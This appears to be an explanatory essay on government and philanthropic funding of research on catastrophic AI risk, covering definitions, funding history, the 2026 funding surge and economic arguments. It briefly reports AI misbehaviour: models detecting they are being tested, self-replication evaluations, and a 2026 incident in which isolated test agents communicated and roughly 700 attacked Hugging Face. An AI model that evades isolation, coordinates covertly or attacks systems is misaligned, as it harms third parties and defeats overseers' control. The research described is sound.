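# The Role of Governments in Funding and Coordinating Research on Catastrophic Risk from AI

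## What this research is and what governments can do for it

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause a disaster and how people could prevent one. Some of it is computer science, some is laboratory biology, and some is closer to law and political science. AI companies, charitable funders, universities, nonprofit groups and governments pay for this work or carry it out. A government can fund research, do it with its own staff, or coordinate the work of others.

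Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or worse. Published definitions set very different thresholds. California enacted SB 53, a law on large AI developers, on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. Under the test set out by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

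A large factory explosion can exceed either of California's thresholds. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, reserves the term "catastrophic risk" in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) for consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival. An official who promises money for "catastrophic risk" without choosing between these definitions could end up funding almost anything from theft prevention to research on human extinction.

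A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) at a given time. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. A regulator can check that number, but it will become outdated, so the law requires a state department to review it every year. The World Internet Conference defines frontier models by capability, without a numerical threshold, which keeps the definition current but leaves more room to argue about who it covers.

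### Where the danger could come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Only some of the risks in each group are catastrophic.

Misuse occurs when a person or group that wants to do harm gets help from a model. For biological weapons, the worry is that models supply expertise that used to take years to acquire. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. It is uncertain how much this helps a real attacker, who still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical lab skills. Cyberattacks require hardly any materials, so a lack of expertise is a larger part of what holds attackers back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann,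 2026) reported that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Defenders can run the same search and repair the flaws if they find them before attackers do.

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting in which people had given it enough access. Experts disagree sharply. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, the report judged that existing systems lacked these abilities. By July, Casper and Mindermann were describing behaviour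 that undermines control, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. Such behaviour makes reassuring test results harder to rely on.

Failures across society can happen without an attacker or a system that escapes. People could hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose the practical ability to take them back, a scenario known as passive loss of control. Many AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) could also share one underlying model and all fail in the same way at once, in finance or in the power supply. There is still little evidence of such failures in real use. Most of the social harms that researchers have documented, such as weaker demand for junior writers, are far from catastrophic. SB 53 excludes slow failures because it counts only harm from a single incident.

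### The kinds of research

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, had tested more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also funds outside research on alignment, which is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its list of *Our priority research areas* covers projects on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and projects on how to design systems that don't attempt them. Specialists often call the first kind of work "control" and use "alignment" only for the second.

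The table also draws on *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which sorts the field into eleven technical approaches.

| Kind of research | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Find out what a model can do or tends to do | AISI tested models on simplified versions of copying themselves to other computers; success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 |
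| Alignment | Make AI systems reliably do what people intend | In "debate", which Delaney and colleagues describe, two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a human judge decides |
| Interpretability | Understand what happens inside a model | Tools that translate a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, into concepts a person can follow |
| Security | Protect models and their safeguards from theft, tampering and attack | AISI compared how much expert effort it took to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, and found a 40-fold difference |
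| Biological and cyber defence | Make attacks harder or less damaging, whichever model the attacker uses | Screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA, a priority for Casper and Mindermann |
| Policy and institutions | Work out which rules and organisations reduce the risk | The World Internet Conference compared how well 24 countries had prepared to govern frontier AI |

These kinds of research have very different needs. Researchers who evaluate a model's most dangerous abilities need access to the model itself, preferably before release and with its safeguards off. Interpretability researchers can learn a good deal from smaller models, which is one reason Delaney and colleagues thought the subject suited universities. DNA screening needs the cooperation of the firms that sell DNA, but not access to a frontier model.

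### Paying, performing and coordinating

Suppose a minister wants to know whether a company's new model would help someone make a pathogen. The most direct way to find out is an uplift study, in which researchers give some people the model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task, and compare the results.

The minister could pay somebody else to run the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this sort, run at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters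 that screen for dangerous requests switched off. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Sentinel Bio (a biosecurity funder), each had one seat on its advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. A ministry could take the same role, choosing the question and paying for the research without needing its own laboratory.

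It would still need someone who could interpret the results. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even on tasks it finished no more often. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research institute. They found that the 2025 models had frequently given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate, so the trial is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models but weak evidence about later ones.

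A government can also do the research with its own scientists. In AISI's study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is broadly consistent with the Massachusetts result, because models in 2025 helped much more with writing a workable plan than with carrying it out in a laboratory. A government with its own team can repeat the test on the next model without arranging a new grant, and the people who advise the minister will have seen the experiment up close. However, the government has to recruit and keep those people.

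Funding research or running a government laboratory does not guarantee that anyone can examine a model before its public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates how tight the timing can be. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A government coordinating this research would try to settle in advance who gets access and for how long, whether different testers measure the same thing, and which agencies hear about a bad result.

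It would also press for agreement on what counts as a bad result. A minister cannot tell from a figure such as 4.7 times the odds whether to worry. Singapore brought companies, government institutes and academics together in May 2026, and the priorities from the meeting paired uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. One laboratory can make the measurements, but the companies and governments concerned have to accept a threshold for it to have any effect.

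### Who pays and who does the work

AI companies can test unfinished versions of their models, remove safeguards and examine how training changed a model's behaviour, while outsiders need permission to do this. The companies also design their own tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI asked its model to predict which biological hypotheses an experiment would support. OpenAI took the correct answers from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics, so it relied on people outside the company even for a test of its own.

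AI companies choose what to study partly based on what they sell. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty dealt with either human feedback in training or interpretability. None dealt with keeping an untrustworthy AI system under control, or with risks from AI systems interacting with one another. Training on human feedback also makes a chatbot more useful to customers, which gives companies a second reason to work on it. The count is more than two years old and excludes unpublished research, so it is better evidence of the companies' incentives than of their current research.

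Philanthropic funders can act quickly. Coefficient Giving, the largest in this field (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), can approve a grant without a parliamentary vote or a public tender, and can back an idea that a cautious committee would turn down. But it cannot make a company give outsiders access.

Universities and nonprofits are independent in the sense that they do not sell the models they judge. SecureBio's test shows how this can help. With one layer of protection switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. But SecureBio could test the model without that layer only because OpenAI allowed it, and a group that depends on a company for access, or on one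 donor for its income, risks losing that support if it is blunt.

Governments have secret information and the legal authority to demand disclosures that no foundation or professor could. Under California's SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish its method for assessing catastrophic risk, report any critical safety incident within 15 days, and regularly send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

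Secrecy matters most in biology. Scientists who study weapons-related questions outside government may unintentionally break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They often use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the relevant data is also classified, particularly data on how other states use AI. Government scientists with the right clearance can check whether the substitutes resemble the real threat.

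A public research body may hold very little of the state's authority. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan had set up by then. All three were technical government bodies with no regulatory powers, whereas the European Union's AI Office could regulate as well as test. An institute without such powers has to ask a company for access to an unreleased model, much as a nonprofit does.

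## How private donors and research groups came to do the work first

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first they wanted to create machines smarter than people as soon as possible. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that such machines would be dangerous unless somebody worked out how to give them the right goals, and the institute made this its main problem. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. It relied on donations, many from people who had made money in technology.

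The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, which gave researchers a place to study the subject within a university. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2013 and the founding of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, to 2014. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who became rich by helping to build Skype, co-founded both and remains one of the field's largest donors.

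The effort was still tiny in 2014. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put the combined budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on existential risk from AI at $1.75 million that year. MIRI and the Oxford institute spent almost all of it.

### The first large gifts

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. Much like a public science agency, the institute published a call for proposals. It received nearly 300 and chose 37 projects to share about $7 million. Most of the winners worked at universities. The money took months to pass through university offices, so the effect showed up in 2016, when AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with some programme in the field and spending of $6.56 million.

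Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, entered the field in the same year as Musk. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The couple still supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organisation originally thought a catastrophe was improbable, but that the stakes were so large that somebody ought to pay attention. Berger, who then worked on global health, was a little sceptical. He now argues that philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical case that most voters would not back and no customer would pay for. That is a good argument for donors going first, but it gives governments no reason to stay out once voters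 do care.

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the work felt highly speculative when the organisation made its early grants, and it lacked both people to fund and a clear idea of what they should do. So it paid mostly for training and for young research centres, and left them free to explore. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS, a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field, some of them in government institutes.

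In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed a much larger grant, $30 million over three years, to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, and received a seat on its board. But OpenAI has since become one of the companies whose models need outside testing.

The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, showed how fragile private funding was. In February 2022 FTX launched a charitable fund that gave roughly $30 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund closed. Groups that had planned around its promises received nothing, and some that had already received money faced demands to return it. FTX had also been one of the largest sources of money for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and includes many of the field's donors. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) shows the movement's grants falling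 steadily after 2022, although data added later changed some of the conclusions.

Donors who paid to start a research centre inside a university could not make the university keep it. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, though not for lack of money. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring or raising funds in 2020, and then chose not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

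### Why public agencies left the field to donors

No government agency was responsible for the problem. Science funders organised their budgets by discipline, and this subject lay between computer science and philosophy. Defence agencies cared about whether their own systems worked. Product regulators dealt with goods already on sale, and the systems that worried MIRI did not exist.

Review panels also had reasons to pass over the subject. A panel usually looks for preliminary results, an accepted method and referees who know the field, and in 2015 an applicant could offer little of this. As late as 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter) opened with an explanation of why anyone should study the safety of human-level AI before knowing whether it would ever be built. In the most recent survey it cited, researchers' median estimate for machines that could do every task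 better than human workers was 2061. A panel awarding three-year grants could reasonably have decided that the work could wait. This explanation is based on how peer review operates, because there is no good record of which proposals panels turned down. There were exceptions, such as the grant the European Research Council awarded Bostrom in 2015 to study decisions about catastrophic threats.

There were also few specialists to apply for funding. By AI Impacts' count, MIRI had the largest technical group in the world at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers. But the Future of Life Institute received nearly 300 proposals, which suggests that applicants were scarce partly because funders had not asked for proposals. A public agency with $10 million could have issued the same call.

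Public money did go to related subjects. From 2017 the US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for work on AI systems that could explain their decisions and on ways to check that self-driving machines behaved as intended. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn, with $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. That year UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, awarded £31 million to a university consortium on responsible AI. AI Impacts left mainstream research of this kind out of its count because the relevance of that research was too hard to judge, so the early totals understate what governments contributed indirectly. Public universities also paid salaries. Two of the groups that Everitt and colleagues surveyed were at the University of California, Berkeley, and another was at the Australian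 National University. The other research agendas they compared came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, nonprofits and companies, and none came from a government laboratory.

The balance shifted towards government funding after the release of ChatGPT. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, and other countries followed. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around this time, in a field that had previously had one main donor. That comparison depends heavily on how much of each public programme's budget counts as safety research, and private giving has since grown so steeply that governments may no longer lead.

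### Private groups in official roles

Several private groups could already test frontier models by the time governments wanted to. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, began as a team at another charity, the Alignment Research Center. In early 2023, before Britain had an AI safety institute, the team tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive the people supervising them, and it evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, specialises in preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they try to. These groups had no legal mandate and relied on companies for access and on donors for most of their funding.

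Some groups now do work that a regulator needs to carry out its legal duties. The European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce rules on frontier models on 2 August 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) records that, in the months before, a charitable fund gave $500,000 to the nonprofit FAR.AI, which was developing tests for the office to detect whether models manipulate people. The fund gave another $200,000 to Apart Research for a team measuring the same thing. A third grant, of $63,000, went to a coalition that had written a common format for evaluation results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government, had already adopted the format.

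These sums are small for a government, so it is odd that a regulator with new legal powers depends on gifts to exercise them. Founders Pledge says the public testers have to subcontract or rely on outside expertise to meet even their basic mandates. As a grantmaker, it has an interest in finding gaps that grants can fill, but it was describing grants it had made. It also gave $100,000 to a British think tank for opinion polling and press work to defend the country's AI safety institutions, including AISI, against their own government's loss of interest.

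Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with Jaan Tallinn and three foundations. Together they contributed just over $10 million. In its second round of grants, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry association. Apollo received money to build monitors for deceptive agents, and SecureBio to test whether agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. An outside charity ran the fund until the charity announced its own closure in June 2025, after which the Forum took over.

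The fund now seems to be winding down. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by a nonprofit that operates a grants platform, found no new grantees in 2026 as of 1 November. Companies spend far more on safety research by their own staff. But over three years, the four companies and their partners provided outside researchers with about as much money as Coefficient Giving can now commit in a single grant. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

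### The turn of 2026

Berger warned in March 2026 that Coefficient Giving might not dramatically increase its AI funding that year. By September it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and training in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It had committed $352 million in August alone.

Better models had made safety experiments more practical, so by early 2025 Coefficient Giving thought the field was short of money and people, and no longer short of useful ideas. Many experts had also come to expect very powerful AI within a few years. Coefficient expected a wave of new donors, and because organisations need time to hire and plan, it wanted groups to start growing before that money arrived.

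No single series covers the whole period. The table puts the available figures side by side.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Spending by the whole field (AI Impacts) |
| 2015 | $3.28m | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56m | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5m | Same, forecast |
| 2018–2022 | – | No comparable total |
| 2023 | $33m | Survival and Flourishing Fund only, all causes (Manifund) |
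| 2024 | $168m | Coefficient Giving only (Coefficient Giving) |
| 2025 | $351m | Coefficient Giving only |
| 2025 | about $566m | Sum of Manifund's estimates for 13 funders, two of them with no 2025 figure |
| 2026 | over $1bn | Coefficient Giving only, expected |
| 2026 | about $1.85bn | Sum of Manifund's estimates for the same 13 funders, expected |

The early figures include research that companies did themselves, which the later ones leave out. The early figures also count money when researchers spent it, whereas the later ones mostly count it when donors promise it. A three-year grant is then counted in full in its first year, which makes recent growth look steeper than the growth in actual research. For example, Coefficient granted $160 million to a new organisation called Resolution, $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI, and more than $70 million over two years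 to Redwood. The recipients will spend much of the total, nearly $300 million, in 2027 or later.

Manifund's estimates count some money twice because funders give to one another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. Private giving roughly tripled in a year, even after generous allowances for these problems.

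Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist at AISI, a public institute, left with members of its alignment team to found Resolution, first called Sequent, with Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. The alignment team had been running the Alignment Project, a grant programme for outside researchers. Resolution's founders planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

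The founders want stronger grounds for confidence than testing can give, and they want them before anyone builds the system. A company can observe that a model behaves well in training and evaluations, but it can only hope that the model will behave the same way on long real-world tasks, where nobody can check everything. One approach is to prove that a training method would reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if it ran for long enough on enough data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Irving and his colleagues intend to prove versions that rest on simplifying assumptions, then bring the training of real models as close to those assumptions as they can. They say that every one of their lines of research could fail, and they are counting on AI systems to do much of the mathematics.

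They had hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million initially. Coefficient gave them $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well they hire and how much computing they need. Resolution says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. The grant is about four times the size of the entire Alignment Project, which several governments, companies and charities supported. These researchers had worked on alignment at AISI before a private donor offered them far more money to do it.

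Irving and his co-founders gave two reasons for not joining an AI company, which could also have paid them well and would have given them access to its models. First, they think the companies' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work there would pull them away from their own research. Second, they may discover that alignment is very hard, in which case, they wrote, "We might need to yell," and that is easier from outside a company.

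The other event of that summer brought private researchers into an AI company during a crisis. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 1,200 of the agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company had never meant to release. A test before public release would therefore not have covered it.

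OpenAI hired security firms and also sought help from METR and Redwood. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, first went to OpenAI's offices on 29 July and spent six days there over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. After the team complained that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and provided more.

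OpenAI also decided which dates the team could examine. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the work. METR says nothing OpenAI removed was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that the three investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

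That admission is unusually candid, and it makes the report easier to trust on the subjects it covers. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but the terms did not allow the investigators to judge whether OpenAI responded adequately. An official investigator with legal powers could have chosen the dates and published without the company's consent. But in July 2026 few public bodies could have sent three people able to make sense of 1,300 very long transcripts within a month.

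### Strengths and weaknesses of private money

Donors can decide quickly. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Speed matters more in this field than in most, because findings about this year's models may have little bearing on next year's.

Some small early grants also did very well. In August 2023, four people with grant budgets on Manifund's platform together gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, which became part of Resolution three years later. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites this as proof that its method works, and Coefficient describes MATS in a similar way. Both funders chose their own best examples, so a fair judgement would need the complete list of early grants, including those that failed. Still, a donor who expects most grants to fail can make such bets, while a public official who has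 to defend each one may not be able to.

Berger makes the stronger claim that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. He told Smith that governments now have institutes but that these have struggled to keep their staff, and that donors can build up expertise that regulators later hire. MATS alumni work in government institutes, which supports his point about hiring. With Resolution, the reverse happened, and donors drew experienced people out of a public institute.

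The most obvious weakness is that so few people decide where the money goes. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total in the table and 54% of the expected total for 2026. The 2026 figure understates the concentration, because the same donors finance several funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round; Tallinn is paying $34 million and Moskovitz, already the main source of Coefficient's money, $29 million. Both are also backing a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. In July 2026 an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) said that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many large donors from elsewhere.

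A researcher whom these few people turn down has almost no other source of funding. Donors can also change their minds. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant it had recommended and partly paid, because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A month earlier, the head of the company that runs its grant rounds had acknowledged that confusion in the 2026 process had delayed decisions, and that some applications had not gone forward despite evaluators' recommendations. Private donors are entitled to do all this with their own money, but a public funder would normally have to publish its criteria and give unsuccessful applicants reasons.

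A field with few donors can also end up pursuing few ideas. In 2014, when two institutes made up nearly the whole field, MIRI's technical programme paid little attention to deep learning, the method behind every frontier model today. Some of MIRI's questions remain relevant, but a field with more funders would have depended less on one group's guess about how AI would develop. Research funding can be narrow even when there is far more money. *A genealogy of AI safety* traced only about $1 million in grants to interpretability, and estimated that scientific interest in the subject was about 37 times what that sum would predict. Companies fund much of the interpretability research themselves, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks, but it suggests that donors' priorities and scientists' interests can differ widely.

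Grantmakers are scarce too. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its work more than money does. This hurts small projects most, since a $30,000 grant can take nearly as much work to assess as a $3 million one. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduces a public database of projects seeking money, describes a $1 million round of small grants that tested demand in 2026. The field no longer lacks applicants, as it may have in 2015. The round drew 581 applications, of which reviewers endorsed 91 and 33 received money.

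The next wave of money may come from employees and early investors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have been planning to list their shares on the stock market, which would let these shareholders sell their holdings, and many of them have said they will give away large parts of the proceeds. Smith reports one estimate that puts the new charitable assets at $370 billion. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, annual giving in the United States would rise by close to $40 billion. Only a fraction would go to research on catastrophic risk, because the same donors support causes from malaria to farm animals. Berger says he has basically no idea how much will reach Coefficient.

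Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on what those companies are worth. If their share prices fell because AI had stopped improving, the damage would be limited, since there would be less to worry about. But prices could also fall because of a financial crisis or a price war, which would leave the models just as capable. Something similar has already happened to the field with FTX, whose money vanished within days.

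Donors who own shares in AI companies also have a stake in what the research finds. If a nonprofit discovers a dangerous flaw in a model, and its largest donors hold shares in the company that made it, the nonprofit could feel pressure even if the donors say nothing. Resolution, which may one day need to raise the alarm, has written hopefully about the money that could reach the field from the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic listing.

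Some funders have taken precautions against conflicts of interest. Coefficient gives away its shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, by default to a malaria charity, so that it does not profit from policies it pays others to promote. This removes its own financial interest but not that of future donors. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It expects to raise around $100 million in 2026, about a tenth of what Coefficient plans to commit.

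## Whether public money is justified: the arguments and the objections

Private donors were on course to commit well over $1 billion to this research in 2026, and AI companies pay for large safety teams, so a finance minister could reasonably ask why taxpayers should add more. Much of the answer comes from an old argument in economics that markets produce too little research. The rest depends on who should check the companies' work and whether a government can do anything that a donor cannot.

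### Why the market pays for too little

A public good is something that everyone can use without using it up and that is hard to keep from others. Private buyers pay for too little of it because each does better by waiting for someone else to buy it. Safety knowledge often fits this description. If a company spends £50 million on finding a reliable way to tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability, and then publishes the method, every rival can use it for free. Most of the benefit goes to those rivals and to people who have never bought the company's products.

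A company that develops a safety method could keep it secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason not to publish safety findings that also improve a product, and that some other findings would help attackers. Secrecy protects the company's investment but leaves other developers' models as dangerous as before. A government can make publication a condition of its grants, with exceptions for findings that would help attackers.

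Trout (2025) adds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that exploratory research has high fixed costs. A laboratory has to hire staff and buy computing before anyone knows whether an idea works, and it spends the same amount whether one company or fifty use the result. Companies can much more easily justify small improvements to established methods. They have refined training on human feedback for years, for example, because it also improves their chatbots. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to look for a new way of building AI systems that would be safer from the start. Trout strongly suspects that companies do too little exploratory research, and calls public grants "essential" for correcting this.

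Companies would also bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, because courts can make a company pay for the damage it causes only up to what it owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company loses no more if the damage is ten times greater. Trout asked which AI developers could survive a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay easily. Many of the start-ups could not, and the fate of OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on whether investors put in more money. Both have grown very quickly since, so a $20 billion claim is less of a threat to them now. But a catastrophe could cost far more than that. A £1 trillion disaster would exceed the combined surplus of all property and casualty insurers in the United States, which is about $1.1 trillion.

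Trout had expected the limits of bankruptcy to be the main problem but concluded that competition matters more. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts will win customers, so it has a strong reason to spend money on that. If it reduces the chance of a rare disaster, customers will notice no difference, and it may fall behind its rivals. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have higher priority. The survey did not cover what companies were doing, so it is only indirect evidence of their neglect. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, would also like governments to require insurance against catastrophes. Insurers would then have a reason to pay for some safety research, though Trout accepts that they would not fund speculative new ways of building AI.

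### A worked example

Suppose a £100 million research project would cut the chance of a £1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.9%. The expected benefit is 0.001 × £1 trillion, or £1 billion, ten times the cost. Someone who paid for it alone would receive the same share of the benefit as they would bear of the loss, so they would expect to gain only if that share were more than 10%.

| Who is deciding | Share of the loss | Expected gain | Worth paying £100m? |
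|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company | 1% | £10m | No |
| Five such companies together | 5% | £50m | No |
| A smaller country | 4% | £40m | No |
| A large country | 20% | £200m | Yes |
| The whole world | 100% | £1bn | Yes |

The five companies would refuse to pay even if they trusted one another completely and signed a contract to share the cost. Together they would spend £100 million to gain £50 million, because 95% of the benefit goes to people outside the agreement. Economists often blame this kind of failure on free-riding, in which each company hopes that another will pay, but here free-riding would only worsen a problem that already exists.

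The smaller country is in much the same position as a company. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the dangers of AI as global externalities, meaning harms that one country's decisions impose on others. A model trained in one country can help an attacker in a second harm people in a third. Three countries that each bore 4% of the loss could profitably share the cost, since they would gain £120 million between them. The large country gains enough to pay alone, but it would still prefer somebody else to pay and may wait to see whether anyone does.

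These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the project cut the chance of disaster by only 0.01 percentage points, it would just break even for the world, and the large country would spend £100 million to gain £20 million. The example also assumes that developers use what the researchers discover. A company may turn down a safer training method that makes its model less useful, and then the research would not reduce the risk. Some safety research also makes AI systems more powerful, an effect known as capability spillover, which can cancel part of the benefit.

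### The case for independent research

Even if companies spent enough on safety research in total, they might all spend it on the same few ideas. When Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of AISI, moved there from Google DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical research to advise on policy, because most of the safety research he cared about seemed to need access that only an AI developer has. He calls this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote shortly before leaving the institute.

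Irving accepts that some experiments are easiest inside a company, such as those that need training at full scale or complete access to the internal workings of the most capable models. But he objects that people who work there come to think these are the experiments that matter. Shared habits and some groupthink narrow the choice further, so the companies' safety work covers "a fairly narrow space of available strategies". Nobody knows whether those strategies will be enough, so he wants outside groups to try others.

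Research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems gives his argument some support. When AISI began this work, no developer had such defences, so AISI's researchers had to simulate them, with one team playing the defenders and another trying to get past them. According to Irving, OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using control monitors. This shows that companies can end up adopting a line of research they once left to others, though it does not prove that AISI caused the change. Redwood Research had worked on the idea earlier with donors' money.

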